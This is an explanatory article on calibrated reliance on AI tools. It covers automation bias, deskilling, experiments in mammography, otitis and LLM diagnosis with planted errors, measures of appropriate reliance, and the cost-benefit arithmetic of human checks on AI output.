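# Adopting AI with confidence and without over-reliance: what guidance should contain and how it has been applied in medicine, science and education

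## What over-reliance on AI is and what adoption guidance tries to achieve

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting AI output that is wrong, or handing AI a task that it should not have. Under-reliance means rejecting or not using AI output that would have improved the result. Hospitals, research bodies, schools and individual users now write guidance to avoid both. They all aim for appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Much of this guidance concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and answer and act through language, but a good part of the evidence comes from older tools, such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan.

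A man in London was invited to a diabetic screening although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the false diagnosis had entered his medical record through a summary written by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. According to an account reproduced by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, the summary did not mention tonsillitis and instead listed chest pain, shortness of breath and likely angina. An NHS representative said that the general practice made "limited use of supervised AI" and that the mistake was a one-off human error. Under supervised use, a member of staff has to decide whether to accept the tool's summary before it enters the record.

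A reviewer who files the angina makes a *commission error*, which means following wrong automated advice. A reviewer who overlooks the missing tonsillitis makes an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to favour automated advice over contradicting information or one's own judgement, can cause both. So can *complacency*, which is when a reviewer stops checking because the tool has given no trouble so far. A complacent reviewer never sees the contradicting information, while a biased one may see it and discount it.

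Other products make similar errors. Healthwatch began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after patients told its local branches that AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, were putting mistakes into medical records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one scribe that swapped a prescribed drug for another with a similar name. Another recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. NHS England guidance, last edited in May 2026, requires staff to check a scribe's notes before adding them to the record. Checking seems to catch fewer errors than such a rule would suggest. When Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, the reviewing physicians caught about a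 quarter to a third of the errors, according to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

A medical practice could ban AI scribes and go back to writing everything by hand. Whether that would be under-reliance depends on the scribes' benefits, which nobody has measured well. Healthwatch quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, as saying that there is some understanding of how much time scribes save but very little of what that time makes possible.

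Some harms take months or years to appear. *Cognitive offloading* means handing mental work to a tool, which may free effort for other work or replace learning. When it replaces practice, people can lose skills they once had (*deskilling*) or fail to acquire them because AI did the work while they were learning (*never-skilling*). Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, imagine a trainee whose AI system immediately classifies a complex fracture and recommends how to fix it. An experienced surgeon can test that recommendation against years of cases, but the trainee may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them.

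### Origins in aviation and process control

These worries predate LLMs and come from psychologists and engineers who studied flight decks, ships and control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aviation. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails, and that automation makes both jobs harder.

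Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill decays without use. An operator who has spent years watching an automated process may have become inexperienced at running it, yet must step in just when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A recent term for the same concern is "never-skilling".

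Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, it is hard to see how a human monitor can tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. Her paper also describes under-reliance at one automated plant, where operators on the night shift went back to manual control whenever no manager was there to stop them.

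Not all of this applies to a doctor with a draft letter, who can usually take a minute to reread it. But one of Bainbridge's design rules, that automatic systems should fail obviously, does apply. LLMs break it because they write an invented diagnosis in the same fluent prose as a correct one.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), defined four terms that much later research adopted. *Use* is when an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so the user is not necessarily at fault. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* gives the narrower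 definitions now common in experiments: misuse is accepting incorrect advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice.

False alarms commonly lead to disuse. Suppose one case in a thousand contains a fault, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also rings in 1% of sound cases. Over 100,000 cases, it will ring correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding understandably to a threshold its designers set without considering how rare the fault is.

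Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explained reliance partly through trust. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so an operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it. They argued for *calibration*, meaning that trust should match what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as in paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers. Trust may also attach to particular functions or to a system as a whole, a property they called specificity. This matters a good deal for LLMs, whose performance varies from task to task, so someone who has seen a model summarise an article well has learned little about how it handles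 a drug dose.

### Appropriate confidence

*Understanding healthcare workers’ confidence in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022), which Health Education England produced with the NHS AI Lab, takes up the idea of calibration. It draws on a literature review and on interviews with health workers, developers, regulators and academics. The report uses the word "confidence" rather than "trust", which it defines as typically all or nothing, while confidence varies by degrees and with circumstances.

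The framework separates two judgements. The first is whether the tool is sound. Regulation, evaluation and careful installation can establish this, and more confidence is then better. The second is how far a clinician should believe a given output about a given patient, where more confidence is not always better. A clinician may consider a tool trustworthy and still give one of its predictions little weight, because it contradicts strong clinical evidence or because the case is unusual. Health Education England graphs this with the user's confidence on the vertical axis and the confidence the case warrants on the horizontal axis. The two are equal along the diagonal, and the user is too confident above it and not confident enough below it.

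Too much confidence in AI can lead to clinical errors when the AI underperforms and nobody checks it, while Health Education England warns that too little may lead to wasted resources, inefficient work and substandard care. Besides automation bias, the researchers describe two biases towards too little confidence: *aversion bias*, which is scepticism about a tool despite strong evidence that it performs well, and *rejection bias*, which Health Education England describes as dismissing a recommendation without due consideration because it contradicts clinical intuition.

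Adopting AI with confidence, in this sense, means believing each output about as strongly as it deserves, which has little to do with enthusiasm or how often people use AI. When making a decision, clinicians know how confident they feel but, like any user, not how much confidence the case warrants. The framework can only point them to things to weigh, such as other clinical information and the tool's intended use. It is based on interviews and earlier literature, which show what practitioners worry about but do not measure how often their confidence is misplaced. Much practical guidance can be understood as an attempt to help users better estimate how much confidence an output warrants.

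### Improving systems and rarer errors

The quantity also changes as systems improve. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave the most capable systems a 50% success rate on software tasks lasting just over two hours, and judged that reliable automation of long or complex tasks was not yet feasible. It projected that, if the trend continued, systems could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues call the report a static snapshot. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and models work as agents, carrying out long series of steps alone or in teams. They still make mistakes, and methods for monitoring them remain imperfect. Because capabilities change this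 quickly, a guideline that lists what AI cannot do may be wrong within a year. It then steers people away from tasks that the systems now do well, and readers who notice may start to doubt its other warnings. Instructions for testing the current tool will probably stay useful longer than a list of its weaknesses.

Better systems make fewer errors, but people find each remaining error harder to notice. Research on visual search partly explains why. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. One cause is that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer faster, sometimes too fast to have found the target.

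Machine advice produces a similar pattern. In one experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters with the help of boxes that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall and answered faster, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped looking closely inside the boxes after a long run of correct ones. Such expectations can change within a few tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants caught a silent defect more often when it came straight after a visible failure, though this advantage shrank when a correct interaction came in between.

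A more accurate AI tool can leave fewer errors in place even if reviewers miss a larger share of them, because the number that go undetected is the number made multiplied by the share missed. In the baggage example, call the miss rate at 50% prevalence *m*. Out of 1,000 bags, screeners miss 500*m* targets. At 1% prevalence there are only 10 targets and the miss rate is 4*m*, so screeners miss 40*m*, less than a tenth as many. If AI errors behave like targets in baggage, which is only an analogy, a more accurate tool leaves far fewer mistakes in the records. The human check does become less useful, however, which is a problem for any policy that relies on it as the main safeguard against rare and serious errors.

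Rare errors may also deprive people of practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a mathematical version of this thought, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which people learn from failures, γ the rate at which unused skill erodes, and *h* the share of cases that people work themselves. Skill holds steady when learning balances erosion, that is, when φπ*h* = γ(1 − *h*). The smallest share that preserves skill is then

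*h*min = γ / (φπ + γ)

As π falls, this share rises towards 1. In an arbitrary example where φ and γ are equal, people must work two-thirds of cases themselves when the AI fails half the time, and about 95% when it fails once in twenty. This result assumes that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers the possibility that checking a correct output builds skill. If it built as much skill as a failure does, π would drop out of the formula, the required share in the same example would stay at one half, and the paradox would disappear. How much people learn from checking correct output is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model.

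### Kinds of guidance and their components

Guidance on these problems varies in how binding it is. Laws bind organisations and can carry penalties. Accreditors approve a hospital or course only if it meets a standard. Professional bodies publish statements about what a competent member should do, and institutions write policies for their staff and students. Individuals set their own rules, such as writing a first draft before consulting an AI. The most binding guidance is often the least able to keep up with the tools, because a legislature may need years to change a law, while an individual can change a personal rule overnight.

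The same components recur across all of these. Guidance sets out which tasks AI may do and calls for tests of the tool, including *local validation*, which means testing it on an organisation's own cases before relying on it there. It also calls for checks on the output. These may use *cognitive forcing*, a work step that makes a person think before accepting advice, such as recording a judgement first, or a *seeded error*, a known mistake deliberately placed in AI output to test whether reviewers catch it. Bainbridge warned against a related idea, saying that operators would stop trusting a system if its designers artificially raised its failure rate to keep them alert. Training aims at *AI literacy*, which means knowing enough about how AI works and fails to use it and judge its output. Guidance may also call for practice without AI to preserve skills, much as pilots keep flying by hand,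 and for organisations to monitor reliance by recording how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

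## Why people accept wrong AI advice, and how reliance is measured

People usually accept wrong AI advice because they don't examine it closely. Examining advice takes time, most advice turns out to be right, and wrong advice often looks much like right advice. Researchers have studied the problem by giving people advice with known errors in it. These experiments show fairly clearly that wrong advice misleads people at every level of experience, but they provide much less evidence of how often this happens in everyday work.

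### From advice to acceptance

AI advice affects where people look as well as what they conclude. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the NHS breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' eyes also settled less often and for shorter periods when they read these cases with the AI. They probably took the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was little to find. The study was small and its test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, but it suggests that some omission errors begin before the reader has found anything to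 evaluate.

Past success makes people check AI advice even less closely. In the target-letter experiment described earlier, participants stopped inspecting the boxes after a long run of correct ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) also cites research in which a good first impression of an AI led to more over-reliance later. Trusting a tool because of its record is sensible up to a point. If it has been right 95 times in the last 100, its next suggestion is probably right, but the record doesn't help people spot which suggestions are wrong.

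The fluent prose of LLMs may make wrong advice more persuasive. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, calls this danger a "fluency trap". The worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Sánchez found no study that tested whether fluent wording increases automation bias, and *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes the warning to opinion pieces and surveys. AI advice may not be especially persuasive, either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases, so people accept wrong AI advice at least partly because of how they treat advice from any source.

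Someone who suspects an error still has to check the advice, and the effort this takes varies greatly between tasks. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but a physician who receives a full diagnosis from an LLM may need to redo most of the diagnostic reasoning to find out whether it is right. Sánchez suggests this difference as one possible reason AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

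People also seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the example that people check an email to their boss more carefully than a judgement about the mood of a tweet. The gain can look small even for serious work. Suppose a check takes five minutes and one draft in fifty contains a serious error. A reviewer who catches every error still spends more than four hours checking drafts for each one found. That may be a good use of time if the error could kill someone, but it will rarely feel that way to the reviewer, because 49 of every 50 checks find no serious error.

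Time pressure makes it harder to spare those five minutes. There is little direct evidence of its effect, because the main experiments with doctors gave everyone the same amount of time. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and expects the pressure to defer to be greatest where there are few specialists and many patients. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, list time constraints among the reasons people may rely on a system they do not particularly trust.

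Accountability can reduce over-reliance by giving the reviewer a personal reason to check. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist who studies automation bias, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. But requiring a clinician to approve every output does not guarantee that they feel accountable or check it, since they can countersign a recommendation without reading it. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be legally liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. A doctor who fears the second outcome more has a reason to defer to the AI.

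### Experiments with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), ran one of the first experiments to measure the effect in breast imaging using supposed AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

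Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience therefore mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, though even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of those mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which in a clinic could lead to needless further tests.

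These figures compare results on different mammograms, and radiologists also make mistakes without AI. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the study did not compare the results with the radiologists' performance without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate, so the 60-percentage-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists does not reliably measure the harm done by the wrong suggestions.

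Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, did collect unaided answers. They showed 259 primary-care physicians and medical students in Sweden 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. Participants had to decide whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it, or showed an acute infection, for which a doctor might prescribe antibiotics. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had invented the scores to favour the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

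Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. It rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs with correct advice but fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice. The table shows the results for those three photographs by clinical experience.

| Experience | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
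| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

In the study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced physicians lost 20 percentage points of accuracy when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, slightly more than the students did. Because the physicians started from a higher level, this was about a third of their accuracy, while the students lost half. Experience seems to have helped mainly by making the physicians better at the task to begin with. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that these physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", because the group's index of automation bias was 0.9, just under the value of 1 that they take as the sign of misleading advice.

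Neither experiment used an LLM, but a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues did (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025; published in *NEJM AI* in 2026). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

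Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points. Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted gap of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The adjusted figure comes from a statistical model, which estimates how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in the other respects that the model includes. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily put somewhat stronger ones on one side. If the stronger ones happened to receive the flawed advice, their ability would have hidden part of its effect, and adjustment would widen the gap. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with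 error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, and adjustment widened that gap too, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

Both gaps are averages over all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on its three sound cases, it must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones, some 23 points lower. Consulting the model was also optional. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, so some physicians may never have read the errors.

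The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot separate two ways a physician can lose marks on a flawed case. The physician might have found the right diagnosis alone but abandoned it because of the model's advice, or might have missed it anyway and lost only the help that good advice would have given. Both widen the gap, which *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, presents as a measurement of automation bias, though a physician in the second situation was not misled in the same sense. Other evidence suggests that the first kind of harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level.

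The trial also did not include physicians without AI training. As Sánchez observes, it therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but not whether the training reduced it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests whether cues about the accuracy of the advice help.

### Planted errors and ordinary practice

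Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their mammography experiment. Hedman and colleagues made 14% wrong, and Qazi and colleagues made 50% wrong for the group that received errors. Tools in clinical use should be wrong much less often, but researchers plant many errors because they would otherwise have almost no wrong advice to study. The 27 radiologists in the mammography experiment each read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with wrong suggestions, so they saw 324 wrong suggestions in total. At an error rate of 1%, they would have seen about 11.

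Experiments like these can measure how often people accept wrong advice when shown it. Estimating how often patients come to harm also requires the tool's error rate, which has to come from tests of the actual tool.

Even the acceptance rate may be higher or lower in a clinic than in these experiments. Participants who see an error in every third case may grow suspicious, and if so, the experiments understate how readily people accept a rare error from a tool that is nearly always right. The experiments may also overstate acceptance, because carelessness harmed no patient, and a clinician with a real patient might try harder or ask for another test. Sánchez concludes that the mammography study shows susceptibility but does not estimate its size in routine screening, which seems right for all three experiments.

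Simulated advice lets researchers decide exactly when the advice is wrong, but the cases they choose may not match a real tool's failures. A real tool may fail mostly on blurred or unusual images, where people struggle too, or it may make mistakes that any clinician would spot at once. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that their three wrongly labelled photographs were more difficult than the rest, which made the wrong advice harder to recognise. Outside medicine, the participants are often a problem too. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven used simulated AI and 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers.

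Some evidence comes from tools in real use, mostly older ones. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article about LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which software for reading electrocardiograms wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%. That acceptance rate is well below what the mammography results might suggest, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

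### Two measures of reliance

The simplest measures of reliance are how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Raees and Papangelis found that many experiments report both. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right, so a doctor who accepts 95% of suggestions may be making good use of an excellent tool or accepting many wrong suggestions from a poor one.

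*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures of appropriate reliance. A person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The measures exclude every case in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. If a doctor and an AI both arrive at pneumonia, for example, we can't tell from the doctor's final answer whether the doctor relied on the AI. Both measures are fractions calculated from the remaining cases, where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

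*Relative AI reliance* = initially wrong answers that the person corrected when the AI was right ÷ all initially wrong answers for which the AI was right

*Relative self-reliance* = initially right answers that the person kept when the AI was wrong ÷ all initially right answers for which the AI was wrong

A low score on the first measure indicates under-reliance, and a low score on the second indicates over-reliance. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that people could learn to recognise. If all of a tool's errors were like that, people could do no better than always follow either their own judgement or the AI, whichever was more accurate on average.

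Hedman and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate both measures for the eardrum experiment. When the AI was right, participants corrected 784 of their 1,530 wrong answers, a relative AI reliance of 0.51. When it was wrong, they kept 148 of their 322 right answers, a relative self-reliance of 0.46. However, the same counts imply a final accuracy of 70%, and the paper reports 75%. The mismatch is entirely in the photographs with right advice, so the figure for relative self-reliance seems sound, but the one for relative AI reliance may be somewhat too low.

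The counts also show that people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. In 284 cases, or 9% of those in which the participant's first answer and the AI's advice were both right, the participant still gave a wrong answer the second time. Participants abandoned a right answer 54% of the time when the AI contradicted it. Most of those changes were probably due to the advice, but a few would have happened on a second look anyway.

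Under-reliance can be the larger problem. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 crowd workers to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Those who received AI advice without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 0.72 but a relative AI reliance of only 0.30, so they mostly kept their own answers, whether those were right or wrong. When the advice came with an explanation that highlighted the words behind it, relative AI reliance rose to 0.39 and relative self-reliance hardly changed.

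Both measures require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, which is a practical weakness. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many people at work see the AI's output from the start, and that a person who has already committed to an answer may cling to it. Recording a judgement first is also a form of cognitive forcing, so measuring reliance this way may change how people treat the advice. The Qazi and Dratsch experiments avoided that problem by not asking for a first answer, so they cannot provide either measure.

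### Why accuracy and appropriate reliance can diverge

Suppose a person working alone would be right in 70 of 100 cases and the AI in 90. The AI is right in 25 of the person's 30 errors, and the person corrects 20 of them after seeing its advice. The AI is wrong in 5 of the 70 cases the person had right, and the person gives up the right answer in 4 of those 5. Assume nothing changes where both were right or both were wrong.

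| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 86 |

Relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 1/5, or 0.2. The AI's advice raised the person's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Always following the AI would have given 90%, so the person on balance lost accuracy by overriding it.

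If *a* stands for relative AI reliance and *s* for relative self-reliance, final accuracy in this example is

accuracy (%) = 65 + 25*a* + 5*s*

Accuracy depends five times as much on *a* as on *s* because the AI could correct the person in five times as many cases as it could mislead them. If the person stopped thinking and accepted all the advice, relative AI reliance would rise to 1, relative self-reliance would fall to 0, and accuracy would rise from 86% to 90%. A more sceptical person who rejected all the wrong advice but corrected only 15 of the 25 errors would have a relative self-reliance of 1, a relative AI reliance of 0.6 and an accuracy of 85%. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would rank the person who accepted everything first and the one who rejected all the wrong advice last.

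By the same formula, a person with AI advice exceeds the AI's 90% accuracy only if 5*s* is greater than 25(1 − *a*), which means they must gain more by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. Someone who corrects 80% of their errors when the AI is right can at best match the AI, by rejecting every wrong suggestion. A person with a perfect score on both measures would reach 95%, because in the last five cases neither the person nor the AI had the right answer.

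Sánchez describes a similar result from a real trial by Goh and colleagues. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access probably ignored much useful advice, although the trial did not establish why they gained so little.

The same problem affects attempts to improve reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. Its users follow half of its recommendations without being able to tell good from bad, and reach 50% accuracy. Two different aids each raise that to 60%. With the first, users follow only 30 recommendations, all of them right, and reject the other 70, including all 30 wrong ones. With the second, they follow 90 recommendations and reject only ten, all of which were right. The first aid makes users better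 at recognising errors, while the second makes them follow the AI more often, including every time it is wrong. The two aids would still appear equally effective in a study that measured only accuracy.

The same behaviour can also look quite different depending on how reliance is scored. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, includes all cases regardless of the person's first answer. In the 100-case example, the person ends up right in 85 of the 90 cases where the AI was right and in one of the ten where it was wrong. Scored that way, they look better at using good advice (94% instead of 80%) and worse at resisting bad advice (10% instead of 20%). Part of the difference comes from the five cases where the AI and the person's first answer were both wrong. These count as over-reliance under the traditional view, even though the person would have made the same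 mistakes without AI.

For some purposes, it matters where an error came from. The person in the example makes 14 errors with the AI and would have made 30 without it, but the AI introduced 4 of the 14. If all errors are about equally serious, using the AI is clearly worthwhile. If the 4 include a drug dose that the doctor originally had right, a hospital might prefer somewhat lower overall accuracy and a better chance of catching such mistakes. Accuracy and the two reliance measures are not enough to decide between these options, because all three give trivial and fatal errors the same weight.

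Relative self-reliance is also hard to measure with precision when the AI is good. In the example it is calculated from only five cases, and keeping one more right answer would have doubled it from 0.2 to 0.4. A more accurate tool would produce even fewer such cases, so an organisation may have to wait a long time for a reliable figure or create the cases itself through seeded-error audits.

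## Choosing tasks for AI and widening its use in stages

An organisation can prevent many errors by keeping AI away from tasks it does badly, but can lose a great deal if it also rules out tasks that AI does well. Four questions help to tell these tasks apart: how accurate the AI is compared with the people who do the task now, how serious an error would be, how easily someone can check the output, and whether doing the task is itself the purpose, as when a student writes an essay in order to learn.

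### Four questions for each task

An AI's error rate means little without a human baseline, and many organisations have never measured one. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) provides one for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study's AI system recommended treatments and did well overall but less well on complex cases. The researchers gave 228 physicians four to six complex written cases each and withheld the AI's advice on one. Without it, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. An AI that was right in 60% of such cases would look unsafe without this baseline, yet it would outperform the physicians. They took a median of 106 seconds per case, so they might do better at a bedside.

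The comparison should include any simpler tool that already does the job. *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an evidence summary from NSW Health in Australia, points out that a hospital may not need AI if an existing solution is better or there is no problem to fix.

How serious an error is depends on how much harm it does and whether anyone can undo it. A clumsy sentence in a draft letter takes a minute to fix, while a wrong drug can kill a patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies test AI under temporarily relaxed state rules. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to reverse. It has so far kept controlled drugs and emergency care out of its prescribing pilots.

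Even within one document, some parts are easier to check than others. A reader can easily rerun a calculation or look up a quotation, but has to read the original to find out what a summary left out. If a proper check takes as long as doing the task, using AI saves time only when people skip the check.

When the value of a task lies in doing it, the AI's accuracy hardly matters. A student learns nothing from an essay that an AI wrote, even if the essay is flawless. Whether to use AI depends on the user as well as the task. A summary of a research paper may save an experienced doctor half an hour but deprive a trainee of practice in reading papers.

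### When a check pays for itself

Checking is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* the share of errors a check catches, *L* the average loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check catches 70% of the errors and each check costs £20. If an error costs £5,000, the average check prevents 0.02 × 0.7 × £5,000 = £70 of losses and is well worth doing. If an error costs £500, it prevents only £7 and wastes £13. The break-even point is a loss of about £1,430 per error.

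The rule is too generous to checking in one respect, because reviewers can also spoil correct output. Let *s* be the share of correct outputs that a reviewer changes into wrong ones, and assume these new errors cost as much as the AI's own. The value of a check is then

(*pd* − (1 − *p*)*s*) × *L*

The example has 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a small *s* causes a large loss. A reviewer who spoils 1% of the correct outputs reduces the £70 by £49.

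Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare, as happened in the baggage-screening task described earlier. The table shows how much these changes matter. Its figures are invented, except for the 30% detection rate, which is roughly what Biro and colleagues found among physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages.

| Situation | Losses prevented per check | Does a £20 check pay? |
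|---|---|---|
| *p* = 2%, *d* = 70%, *L* = £5,000 | £70 | Yes |
| Same, but *L* = £500 | £7 | No |
| Same as the first row, but *d* = 30% | £30 | Yes |
| Same as the first row, but the reviewer spoils 1% of correct output | £21 | Barely |
| A better tool: *p* = 1%, *d* = 35%, *L* = £5,000 | £17.50 | No |

In the last row, the tool makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only half as large a share of them. Errors now get through in 0.65% of outputs, up from 0.6%, and checking is no longer worthwhile. Without any check, errors would get through in 1% of outputs, so the organisation would do better to look for a cheaper check or to check only the outputs most likely to be wrong.

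Like overall accuracy, *d* weights trivial and fatal errors equally, so an organisation that wants to use the rule should measure *d* on the errors it most wants to avoid.

Whether to use the AI at all must be calculated separately. If a person spends £60 worth of time on each case and makes a £5,000 error in 1% of them, the average cost is £110 per case. Using the figures in the table's first row, the AI with a human check costs £50 plus the price of the tool, made up of £20 for the check and £30 for the errors that get through. Although the AI alone makes twice as many errors as the person, refusing to use it would be under-reliance.

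### What people and AI achieve together

In that calculation the person and the AI together do better than either alone, but experiments show that this is far from guaranteed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which allows comparison between studies that use different scales. On average, the combinations beat people alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

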